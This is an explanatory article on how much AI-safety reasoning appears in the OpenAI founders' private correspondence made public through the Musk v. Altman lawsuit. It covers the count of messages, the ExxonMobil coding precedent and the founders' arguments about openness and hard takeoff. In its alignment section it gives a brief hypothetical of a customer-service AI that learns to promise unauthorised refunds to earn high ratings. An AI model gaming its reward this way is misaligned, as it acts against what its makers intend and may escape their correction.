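# How much safety reasoning appears in AI founders' private correspondence

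## The letters and how they became public

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its first years the founders often wrote to one another, by email and text message, about what to build, whom to hire, how to pay for it and who should be in charge. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, later became opponents in a lawsuit. Between March 2024 and May 2026 their dispute made much of this correspondence public, along with the private notes of a third founder, Greg Brockman.

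The founders publicly presented AI as capable of great harm as well as great good, and their laboratory as a safer place for it than a large company. Readers of the letters can examine how much the founders reasoned about that danger in private, and how much they wrote about control, money, talent and rivals.

Private writing seems well suited to the question because an email to a co-founder usually has a practical purpose, while a launch announcement is meant to persuade outsiders. Private messages sometimes also explain the public ones. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a public compilation of the messages, includes one from December 2015 in which Musk tells Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent.

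The letters were private but not necessarily candid. Many of the surviving emails went to Musk, then the laboratory's main funder, and people choose their words when they write to a funder. Colleagues also tend not to write down what they agree on. So if the letters contain little about safety, that could mean the founders used safety mainly as a public justification, or that they all took the danger for granted and had no need to repeat it.

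Many readers of the trial documents have already settled on the first explanation. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* described leaders quickly consumed by power struggles and quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance: "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" The article relies on a handful of episodes, at least one of them ambiguous. In 2017, OpenAI executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator", which might reflect a quarrel over power or a fear of what one man would do with AI.

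### AGI, alignment and catastrophic risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, argue its court cases and design its next product as well as the people who do those jobs, whereas a chess program can only play chess. The founders meant to build AGI, and most of their arguments about money and control make little sense unless the reader knows that they thought they were arguing over who would own the most powerful technology in history.

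Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Some of the founders call it the control problem. Suppose a shop trains a customer-service system to earn high satisfaction ratings, and the system learns to promise refunds that the shop never agreed to pay. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system does what its training rewarded, and the shop wanted something else. A shop can notice this and switch the system off. The worry about AGI is that its makers might not notice in time, or might not be able to switch it off. (The word itself is a poor guide to the topic. When Musk wrote in November 2015 of "the alignment of incentives", he was talking about salaries and stock.)

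Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One example is an AI system teaching a small group to make and spread a virus deadlier than any natural one. The term doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a hiring program unfairly rejecting older applicants.

### The correspondents and their company

Seven people matter most in the letters:

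- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and put in $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).
- Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups (the "YC" of the emails), when he proposed the laboratory to Musk in 2015. He later became OpenAI's chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, who signs himself "gdb", handled much of the early hiring and kept the journal. He later became OpenAI's president.
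- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who came from Google, was the leading scientist of the group.
- Shivon Zilis served as Musk's liaison to OpenAI in 2017, and afterwards sat on its board.
- Andrej Karpathy, one of the first researchers, left for Tesla after Musk recruited him in 2017.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that the others regarded as their chief rival. He is more often a subject of the letters than a writer of them.

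OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), the founders concluded early in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than they expected to raise from donors. That summer they and Musk agreed that the next step was to create a for-profit company. Musk registered one in September, but the talks collapsed the same month. OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the role of chief executive, and that the others refused. Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and in February 2018 he resigned as co-chair. In March 2019 the remaining founders set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit, which let investors earn a return up to a fixed limit. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised again as a public benefit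 corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its nonprofit kept formal control. Investors valued it at $852 billion by the time of the trial, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

This outline relies on OpenAI's account, and OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit. The dates are not in serious dispute. The two sides fought over whether the founders had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a charity, and whether Musk himself had wanted it to become a business.

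### How private papers reach the public

These letters came out because American civil lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, including private ones. The documents go to the other side's lawyers, and the public sees one only if somebody then uses it, usually by attaching it to a court filing or showing it at trial. In either case the document becomes an exhibit, a numbered item of evidence. A party can also publish its own copies without involving a court, as OpenAI did more than once.

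Published letters often have names, addresses or whole passages blacked out. The public version of Musk's February 2016 email to the other founders about DeepMind's progress ends in a long black block, and Sutskever's July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, on "the business of building AGI", breaks off the same way. The sender's name is still missing from a January 2016 email to Musk arguing that publishing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a phone number, a trade secret or a paragraph about catastrophic risk, so any claim about how little the founders wrote on a subject has to allow for the missing text.

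The releases came in five main waves. In each, one or both sides selected papers to help win an argument about a charity and its money, not to document anyone's views on AI risk.

Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, in a California state court. In March OpenAI responded by publishing a selection of old emails on its blog. The company chose them to support its claim, as summarised by the San Francisco news site SFist (2026), that Musk himself had agreed by 2018 that OpenAI would probably need large investors and a for-profit arm.

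The second wave of disclosures came from Musk. In August 2024 his lawyers opened a new case in federal court with an 83-page complaint (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), and in November his side put many of the founders' emails into the court record. That same month he asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared charitable purpose, so emails from 2015 and 2016 in which the founders discussed that purpose helped his case.

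OpenAI replied on December 13, 2024, with the post in whose title it accuses Musk of having wanted a for-profit all along. The post arranged the material as a timeline and added text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration papers of the company Musk had created in September 2017. Several of the longest items are about computing hardware and its cost, as one would expect from a company trying to prove that it had needed billions of dollars. They are a reason to be careful with raw page counts.

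Parts of Brockman's private journal became public in January 2026. Musk's lawyers had obtained it through discovery and quoted short extracts in a filing to show that the co-founders had hidden their plans from Musk. OpenAI responded on January 16 with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which set the extracts beside longer passages and marked in blue the words Musk's side had used. The difference is sometimes large. According to the filing, Musk insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller notes of that call, from September 2017, Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into a company, a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's longer version also has cuts. At one point in the entry for November 6, 2017, a bracketed ellipsis replaces text of unknown length.

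Brockman's notes mix his own thoughts, written without a reader in mind, with running notes in shorthand of what Musk, Altman or Sutskever said on calls and in meetings. The running notes are evidence about those speakers only as far as Brockman heard them correctly and wrote down what mattered.

The trial produced the last and most varied wave of documents, in April and May 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limited both sides to exhibits on lists they had already filed. Without her express permission, jurors could see a document only after she had admitted it or the parties had agreed it was admissible. She also ordered the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day, and told the parties to confer about which of Microsoft's proprietary documents should stay sealed. Microsoft,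 OpenAI's main early investor, was also a defendant. From May 4 the court streamed live audio of the proceedings on YouTube, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial*.

These exhibits extended the record well past 2019. They included messages that Altman sent in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him, and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about their common competitor. Safety received less attention in the courtroom. Law360's docket page for *Musk v. Altman et al* shows that in February, before the trial, the two sides filed briefs over what the jury should see, and that AI safety was among the disputed subjects. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked during the trial what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers answered that existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something equally final, was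 outside the scope of the case.

### The verdict

Musk wanted Altman removed and up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding and immediately dismissed his claims.

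Two claims against OpenAI and its executives failed because they were brought after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years here. The claims were breach of charitable trust (misuse of money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (unfair profit at another's expense). A related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the verdict form has answers only to the questions about timing.

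So the jury did not decide whether the founders broke a promise, let alone whether they had meant what they said about safety. People on both sides of that argument sometimes cite the trial as if it had vindicated them. The trial supplied documents and sworn testimony but did not settle how to interpret them.

Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his complaint that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case". Eight days after the verdict, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal. They were also preparing for a possible second phase before the trial court, on his separate claim that OpenAI and Microsoft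 broke competition law when they raised money for OpenAI. As of December 2026, no appeal ruling is known, and the May judgment appears to stand. Either proceeding could still make more of the founders' papers public.

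## What counts as safety reasoning, and how often it appears

Counting the word "safe" is a poor way to measure how much the founders reasoned about danger. The word and its variants ("safety", "unsafe", one misspelling) occur 29 times in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* between May 2015 and March 2019. Fourteen of those are in two drafts of public documents that Altman sent to Musk for comment. Elsewhere the word can appear without any reasoning about safety. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": better results, more processors, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. Musk's plainest statement that AI could turn out badly, from April 2016, doesn't contain the word.

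Safety reasoning here means text that gives a reason why AI could cause grave harm, or that draws a conclusion about what to do from such a reason. A five-step scale separates intermediate cases, such as Sutskever's adjective, from both a promise to stop work and silence. A yes-or-no test would have to group the adjective with one or the other.

### Five steps and four dangers

- **No mention.** The message contains nothing about AI being dangerous. Brockman's February 2016 list of salary offers is an example.
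- **Label.** The writer uses a word such as "safe" without indicating what could go wrong, as Sutskever did in July 2017.
- **Claim.** The writer states that AI, or some way of developing it, is dangerous. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent told Musk that OpenAI's policy of openness "may increase the risk to the world".
- **Argument.** The writer moves from a danger to something people should do about it. Sutskever replied to that correspondent's worry by reasoning that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.
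- **Rule or sacrifice.** The writer commits to a rule, or gives something up, because of a danger. In November 2015 Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might threaten humanity's safety.

The steps measure how much a danger affects what the writer proposes. They don't measure sincerity, since a founder could propose a rule for show, or worry constantly without writing about it.

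The founders also worried about different dangers, and one could fear any of them without fearing the others. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately use a working system to do harm. Racing means developers skip precautions for fear of losing to a competitor. Concentration of power means one person, company or state controls AGI and, through it, everyone else.

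All four appear in the two public drafts. In the announcement he sent Musk in March 2019, Altman included machines with wrongly specified goals, malicious people who subvert AI systems, and a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise. The draft of OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles from April 2018, has a promise not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". (The 2019 draft also mentions an out-of-control economy that grows without improving people's lives, which fits none of the four.)

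It is debatable whether fear of concentrated power counts as safety reasoning. An AGI could do exactly what its owner wanted and still leave everyone else at the owner's mercy, so the fear is partly about AI and partly about the owner. The founders also raise it in these letters while bargaining over who the owner will be. The main count therefore covers only misalignment, misuse, racing and unspecified harm from AI, grouped here as "danger from AI itself". A second count adds concentration of power.

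### The count

Searches found no published coding of the founders' emails, so the count below is this reference's own.

The nearest published work, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), tracks words related to ethics and safety in OpenAI's public writing. It covers 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, dated December 2015 to July 2025. In the web articles, "safe" and its variants appear 13 times in 2016, 30 times in 2018, 121 times in 2019 and 687 times in 2024. "Alignment" first appears in 2018, when it is used twice. The founders hardly ever use "alignment" in its technical sense in their letters, but they hardly used it in public then either, so we can infer little from its rarity in their private writing.

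Other researchers have also studied public texts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares one essay by Altman with one by Dario Amodei, who heads the rival laboratory Anthropic. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines a wider group of executives, but it includes nothing by Musk or Hassabis because neither had published an eligible text. For Musk at least, the private letters are a fuller written record than the texts used in such studies.

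The new count runs from Altman's first email to Musk, on May 25, 2015, to their exchange of March 11, 2019. It leaves out a few text messages from October 2022. The rules are these:

- Each email is one message, and so is each turn in a text conversation. A forward without new words does not count.
- Text that a sender pasted in, such as a contract or a draft, belongs to the message that carried it.
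- Each message gets the highest step it reaches, judged only by its own words. Musk's "Yup" in reply to Sutskever's argument about openness therefore counts as no mention.
- For the other subjects, one sentence or list item is enough. An email can appear in several rows of the table, except that the logistics row holds only messages with no other subject.

This gives 79 messages and roughly 13,000 words.

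| Subject | Messages | Share of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, ownership and legal form | 28 | 35% |
| Money and computing | 28 | 35% |
| Recruitment and pay | 20 | 25% |
| Rivals | 19 | 24% |
| Danger from AI itself (claim, argument or rule) | 8 | 10% |
| Only logistics, thanks or brief assent | 17 | 22% |

On the five-step scale, 66 messages don't mention danger from AI itself, five contain only a label, one reaches a claim, four reach an argument and three reach a rule. The founders seldom raised the subject, but when they did, they usually went on to discuss what OpenAI should do about it. If they had mentioned safety only for show, the messages might have contained many labels and claims but few conclusions about what to do.

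Misuse appears in four of the eight messages, misalignment in three and racing in three. Some messages include more than one danger, and in three the writer doesn't specify any. Nobody treats racing as a danger before January 2018. Before then, the writers say plenty about competition, but they treat it as something to win.

The eight are also unevenly spread. Five date from November 2015 to April 2016, when the founders were setting up the laboratory and explaining it to the press. None of the 38 messages from September 2016 to the end of January 2018 states a danger from AI itself. That period includes the whole negotiation over turning OpenAI into a company, when readers would most want to know whether the founders discussed safety.

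Some of the gap must come from how the letters were selected for publication, since a message about misalignment would not have helped OpenAI's case about money and control. The count covers only the published letters.

### How far the result depends on the rules

The percentage depends on several choices that a reasonable reader might make differently, so the next table gives results for different choices. Its last column counts only the words in passages about danger, not the whole messages containing them.

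| Rule | Messages | Words about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 8 of 79 (10%) | about 700 of 13,000 (5%) |
| Implied danger counts too | 12 of 79 (15%) | about 900 of 13,000 (7%) |
| Concentration of power added | 14 of 79 (18%) | about 1,100 of 13,000 (8%) |
| Drafts of public text left out | 4 of 73 (5%) | about 300 of 11,000 (3%) |
| Drafts left out, concentration added | 8 of 73 (11%) | about 650 of 11,000 (6%) |

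**Implied danger.** The strict rule has some odd results because the main count excludes passages that imply a danger without stating it. In his first email, Altman asked whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, which implies that he thought it dangerous, but he didn't state the danger. A month later he proposed that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but he didn't say safety from what. The other two borderline cases are weaker. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever remarked in passing that AI experts were wrong to dismiss safety, and in April 2018 Zilis reported that fast progress was making OpenAI's staff worry about AGI arriving sooner than they had thought. Counting all four gives the "about a dozen" that a quick first reading suggests.

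Counting fear of concentrated power as safety reasoning adds six more messages. Two are versions of the launch announcement. The other four are Musk's remark about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", Zilis's notes on the 2017 negotiation, the long email in which Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship", and Musk's complaint in December 2018 that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. The count excludes messages in which a founder merely wants to beat Google or worries that China will take what OpenAI develops. Including them would mostly erase the distinction between fearing a rival's power and wanting to win.

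This addition matters most for 2017. The 38-message gap now contains two messages about danger, one of them among the longest in the archive. The effect is even larger when measured in words. With the public drafts excluded, that one email to Musk contains more than a third of everything the founders and their correspondents wrote about any of the four dangers.

Six messages contain text meant for outsiders: the two launch paragraphs, Brockman's proposed answers to a fact-checker at *Wired*, Musk's reply to a question from *The New York Times*, the Charter, and the March 2019 announcement. Four of these are among the eight messages in the main count. Of the other four in that count, the unnamed correspondent wrote one and the founders wrote three, which contain Altman's bylaw, Sutskever's reasoning about openness, and a passage in a January 2018 email in which Brockman argued for more work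 on safety.

Half of the messages that state a danger from AI carry words written for the public. Of all the results, this one counts most against the view that the founders reasoned about safety among themselves. But leaving the drafts out probably goes too far. The Charter contains a promise to stop competing with another project under certain conditions, and the people who wrote it presumably discussed that promise first, in conversations that are not in the archive.

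A tally of messages counts a two-word email the same as a thousand-word one. Counting words corrects for that, but it lets a few long technical emails dominate the total. Two progress reports by Sutskever, from June and July 2017, make up about a seventh of the archive's words. A draft contract with Microsoft that Altman pasted into an email in September 2016 runs to about 660 words, nearly as many as all the passages on danger from AI itself combined.

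Counting every word of any message that mentions a danger raises the share to 21 percent, but that figure is close to meaningless because it includes so much text about other subjects. Brockman's January 2018 email, for example, is about 760 words long, and only about 60 of them deal with safety or racing. Most of the rest is about fundraising, hardware, hiring and how OpenAI's results compared with its competitors'.

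The most generous combination, which counts both implied danger and concentration of power, gives 17 messages, or 22 percent. Counting brief replies such as "Yup" and "Sounds fine" as agreement with the reasoning they answer would add four more and bring the share to 27 percent, which is still below control and money at 35 percent each but slightly above recruitment and rivals. Danger was a minor subject in the published letters under all of these rules, though its share depends heavily on the rule chosen.

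### The ExxonMobil precedent

A well-known study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), compared the company's private papers with its public statements. In 2015 journalists had published internal ExxonMobil documents about climate change. The company released some documents of its own and challenged critics to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes did so, and then had to defend their counting against the company.

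They gathered 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like opinion pieces. They then coded each document for acceptance or doubt that warming is real and caused by humans, for acceptance or doubt that it is serious, and for doubt that it can be solved. One author coded everything, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents to check that they agreed. They agreed 89 percent of the time on the overall position about human causes.

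Among documents that took a position on the cause of warming, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal papers accepted that warming was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

The coding rules affected the results there too. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts that were reasonable at the time, which they judged by when the UN's climate panel reached its conclusions. Without that allowance, 61 percent of the internal papers that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, and only 17 percent acknowledged it without also doubting it. The contrast with the advertorials is then weaker, because the internal papers look hesitant instead of confident.

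Their method would reflect well on OpenAI's founders. All eight messages in the main count take the position that AI, or some way of developing it, could be dangerous. The closest thing to a denial in the archive is in an email from *The New York Times*, which quotes Mark Zuckerberg calling such fears far-fetched. ExxonMobil advertised doubts that its own researchers had largely set aside, but the founders' letters don't show them privately denying dangers they warned of in public.

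But critics of the founders mostly complain about their silence on safety, and the ExxonMobil percentages exclude documents that take no position. Twelve of the 32 internal papers took no position on the cause of warming, and Supran and Oreskes had no reason to find that suspicious. A paper about measuring carbon dioxide in the ocean need not discuss where it came from. Similarly, an email about salaries might have no need to mention safety. A low count is evidence against the founders only if there is some further reason to think that a person who cared about the danger would have raised it in those messages.

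ExxonMobil disputed the study for years. In 2017 it argued that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the findings. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that their sample already included both advertorials. Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president of research and development, later published a fuller critique, which Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises. Swarup objected that the study compared Mobil's public statements with Exxon's internal papers, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also objected that the study covered only a tiny fraction of Mobil's advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had selected them.

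Swarup also relied on a review that the company had commissioned from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, Neuendorf found that the study selected documents inconsistently from one type to another and had no data on how the public received the advertisements. Neuendorf's most troublesome point, which Legal Newsline quotes, was that the investigators did the coding themselves. Neuendorf said that coders should not know what the research is trying to show, and that these were "as non-blind as could be imagined".

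Supran and Oreskes tested the complaint about sampling in 2020 by searching again. They went through 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming. Of these, 72 percent expressed doubt, compared with the original 81 percent. They also found doubt in advertisements that ExxonMobil ran after the merger, so the problem was not confined to Mobil.

Supran and Oreskes (2020) had less to say in response to the objection about blind coding. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, they pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's review to help defend itself in court, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Both are reasons for caution about the review, but neither answers the objection. High agreement between two coders doesn't fully answer it either, if both know what they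 expect to find.

The same weakness affects the count of the founders' letters more severely. Its only coder knew the question, and nobody did a second reading. With only eight messages in the main count, a second coder who disagreed about two of them would change the result by a quarter. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, later used an algorithm to compare the wording of 180 company documents, which leaves less to a coder's judgement. The founders' published letters contain too little material to do that convincingly, with only about 700 words on danger from AI itself, more than half of them in drafts for the public.

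## What the founders wrote about dangerous AI and safeguards

### The case for building it anyway

The earliest message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from May 25, 2015. In it, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers could earn as much as people at a successful start-up, and the laboratory would "aggressively support" regulation.

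Altman's conclusion also depends on two premises he doesn't argue for, that it matters who builds AI first and that adding another laboratory won't make things worse. A new, well-funded competitor could make Google hurry, and someone who believes that nobody can stop AI may still think people can slow it down. Musk didn't raise this. He replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation", but the published letters don't include that conversation.

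Altman has since moved some way towards the restraint he dismissed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, he and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Like a halt, such a limit works only if every leading developer observes it.

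In November 2015, Musk offered Altman as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. His reason for joining was that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", "then action should follow belief". He wrote that he would also have to "bite the bullet" and publicly admit he was involved.

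Few of the founders' messages link a personal sacrifice to the danger so directly. But Musk didn't explain why AI is a threat or how the laboratory would reduce it, and Altman's reply was about office space, legal help and possible names. The following April, Musk sounded less sure that the laboratory would reduce the danger. He asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, and described the laboratory's goal as safe AGI "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised him one of the first machines.

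The count of eight messages in 79 excludes the November and April messages, which came out at the trial and are not in the email archive. Adding the trial exhibits might not raise the share, because they also include many documents about leases, donations and tax.

Brockman's journal contains one statement about the danger of AI from the 2017 negotiation, while the email archive contains none from that negotiation. In the notes of a September call, which OpenAI published, Sutskever and Musk compared legal forms. Sutskever disliked an ordinary corporation because it would not be "beholden" to anything. He preferred a new company bound to a mission, and one way to word the mission was "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and "friendly" is an older term for an AI system whose aims are good for people. Musk agreed that this sounded better, but he may have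 been agreeing only about the legal form, because he then said he had never heard of a B-corp, or public benefit corporation, until Altman brought it up.

Building AGI to reduce the risk from AGI makes sense if somebody will build it regardless, and if a friendly system that comes first can protect people from unfriendly ones that come later. Altman stated the first premise in 2015, but the archive contains no explanation of the second. The owner of the first system might use it to stop everybody else. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman described three proposals for safe development to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run. That would deal with unsafe rivals, but it would give one company the kind of power that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk in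 2017.

OpenAI did not adopt Sutskever's wording. Its 2018 Charter begins with the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, which left a sentence nearly identical to the Charter's first line. The change is smaller than it sounds because that line had no safety language either, although in the second line OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

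### The dispute over openness

The founders launched OpenAI with a plan to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, and in interviews they praised open-sourcing, the free publication of code and methods. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk received an objection from Hassabis. The sender's name is redacted in the email archive but visible in the copy used at the trial. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the email.

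Hassabis tells Musk that openness won't "magically solve the safety problem" and is "actually very dangerous". To explain why, he mostly relies on a link to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, and he mentions other considerations without naming them. He asks to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman. Within an hour Sutskever sent back the most complete piece of safety reasoning in the archive, a summary of the blog post's argument. The argument depends on a hard takeoff, a very fast rise of an AI system from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever compresses it into one sentence and leaves the fifth and sixth steps below unstated:

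1. A hard takeoff occurs.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. OpenAI publishes everything it learns, so anyone can build on it.
4. Someone unscrupulous has access to an overwhelming amount of hardware.
5. That person skips the extra work that safety requires, and so finishes first.
6. Once the unsafe system has taken off, nobody can catch up with it or correct it.

It follows that a laboratory that publishes everything could help to cause the disaster it was founded to prevent.

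Removing any one of the first four premises makes the argument much weaker. If AI improves slowly, other people have time to notice an unsafe system and prepare defences. If safety takes no extra work, even a careless builder may end up with a safe system. A laboratory that keeps its methods to itself gives the careless builder no help, and a builder without enough hardware can't do much with published methods.

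Sutskever states the first two premises conditionally and doesn't estimate how likely they are, but he concludes unconditionally that OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI. He says the "open" in OpenAI means everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it's "totally OK to not share the science". For now, he wants to keep sharing everything because it helps with recruitment.

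The weak point of this policy is timing, because OpenAI would have to recognise that it was close to building AI while it could still act, and it could not take back papers it had already published. How much those papers matter depends on what is holding AI back. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters of computers played a less important role. If so, early papers would supply what an unscrupulous builder with plenty of hardware lacked. By July 2017 he put more weight on hardware, and expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough of it. On that view, the race to buy computers is more dangerous than it first seemed, and publishing is less so.

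Musk answered "Yup" five minutes after Sutskever's email. The published thread contains nothing from Altman or Brockman, and no reply to Hassabis. Hassabis had an interest in the matter, since a rival that gave its research away could erode DeepMind's lead, but Sutskever conceded most of Hassabis's argument.

Brockman made a counter-argument that March in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*. The fact-checker asked whether OpenAI thought that putting AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a malicious system in private hands. Brockman wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers and might hold back a dangerous technology.

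This is a reasonable case for openness if AI systems improve at a similar pace, but in a hard takeoff one system pulls so far ahead that the others can no longer keep it in check. Brockman had received Sutskever's email about that scenario eleven weeks earlier. If he thought it unlikely, he didn't explain why to *Wired* or Musk. Musk approved the answers with "Sounds good".

Musk defended his concerns publicly in April 2016, when *The New York Times* asked him about Zuckerberg's remark that such fears were far-fetched. He answered that history shows that every powerful technology is a "double-edged sword", that AI is arguably the most powerful of all, and that a Microsoft chatbot had just turned "incredibly negative" very quickly. He concluded that people should be cautious and make sure that AI's power is "widely distributed". The history and the chatbot support his claim that AI can do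 harm, but not his remedy. Hassabis's objection was that one form of wide distribution could make the harm more likely. Musk could have answered it with Sutskever's distinction between sharing the benefits and sharing the science, but he didn't mention that distinction.

By May 2016, OpenAI's position on openness was already less absolute than its reputation suggested. Google's policy staff wanted to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that all closed AI was wrong. According to The Verge, Brockman told Musk he planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping their work proprietary and might earn revenue itself one day.

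OpenAI later made Sutskever's policy official in its 2018 Charter, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". But Altman also saw competitive reasons to publish. In October 2022 he told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, before a competitor did. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reprints the message. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. He wrote two sentences about risk, saying that OpenAI could probably make a "more aligned" model than others would and that a system of that ability no longer posed much danger.

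OpenAI cited Sutskever's email in a March 2024 blog post as proof that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The body of the post quotes the email from "As we get closer to building AI", one sentence after the hard-takeoff argument. The quotation shows that the founders planned to become less open, but omits their stated reason, the danger of an unsafe AI.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, drew the opposite lesson from the letters. He told The Decoder (2024) that most of what they contain about DeepMind is "absolute rubbish", and that they are an argument for more openness because the public, not a few billionaires, should make such decisions. His objection is about who decides, and it doesn't answer the hard-takeoff argument, because an unscrupulous builder would also have access to research shared with the public.

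### Brockman's case for safety work

On January 31, 2018, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that night with a long plan for growth. Among the ways to keep what he called the moral high ground, he proposed more work on "the safety/control problem, rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". He explained, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

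Brockman concluded that OpenAI should publicly adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. He was adapting a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war, and meant that OpenAI would rather lose to a competitor than "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The reasoning is sound in itself, since winning a careless race is worth nothing if the race could kill everyone. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the email, in which Brockman asks for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

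The words "you've noted" mean that Musk had already complained about other laboratories doing safety work for show. The complaint isn't in the archive, so he presumably made it in conversation or in an unpublished message.

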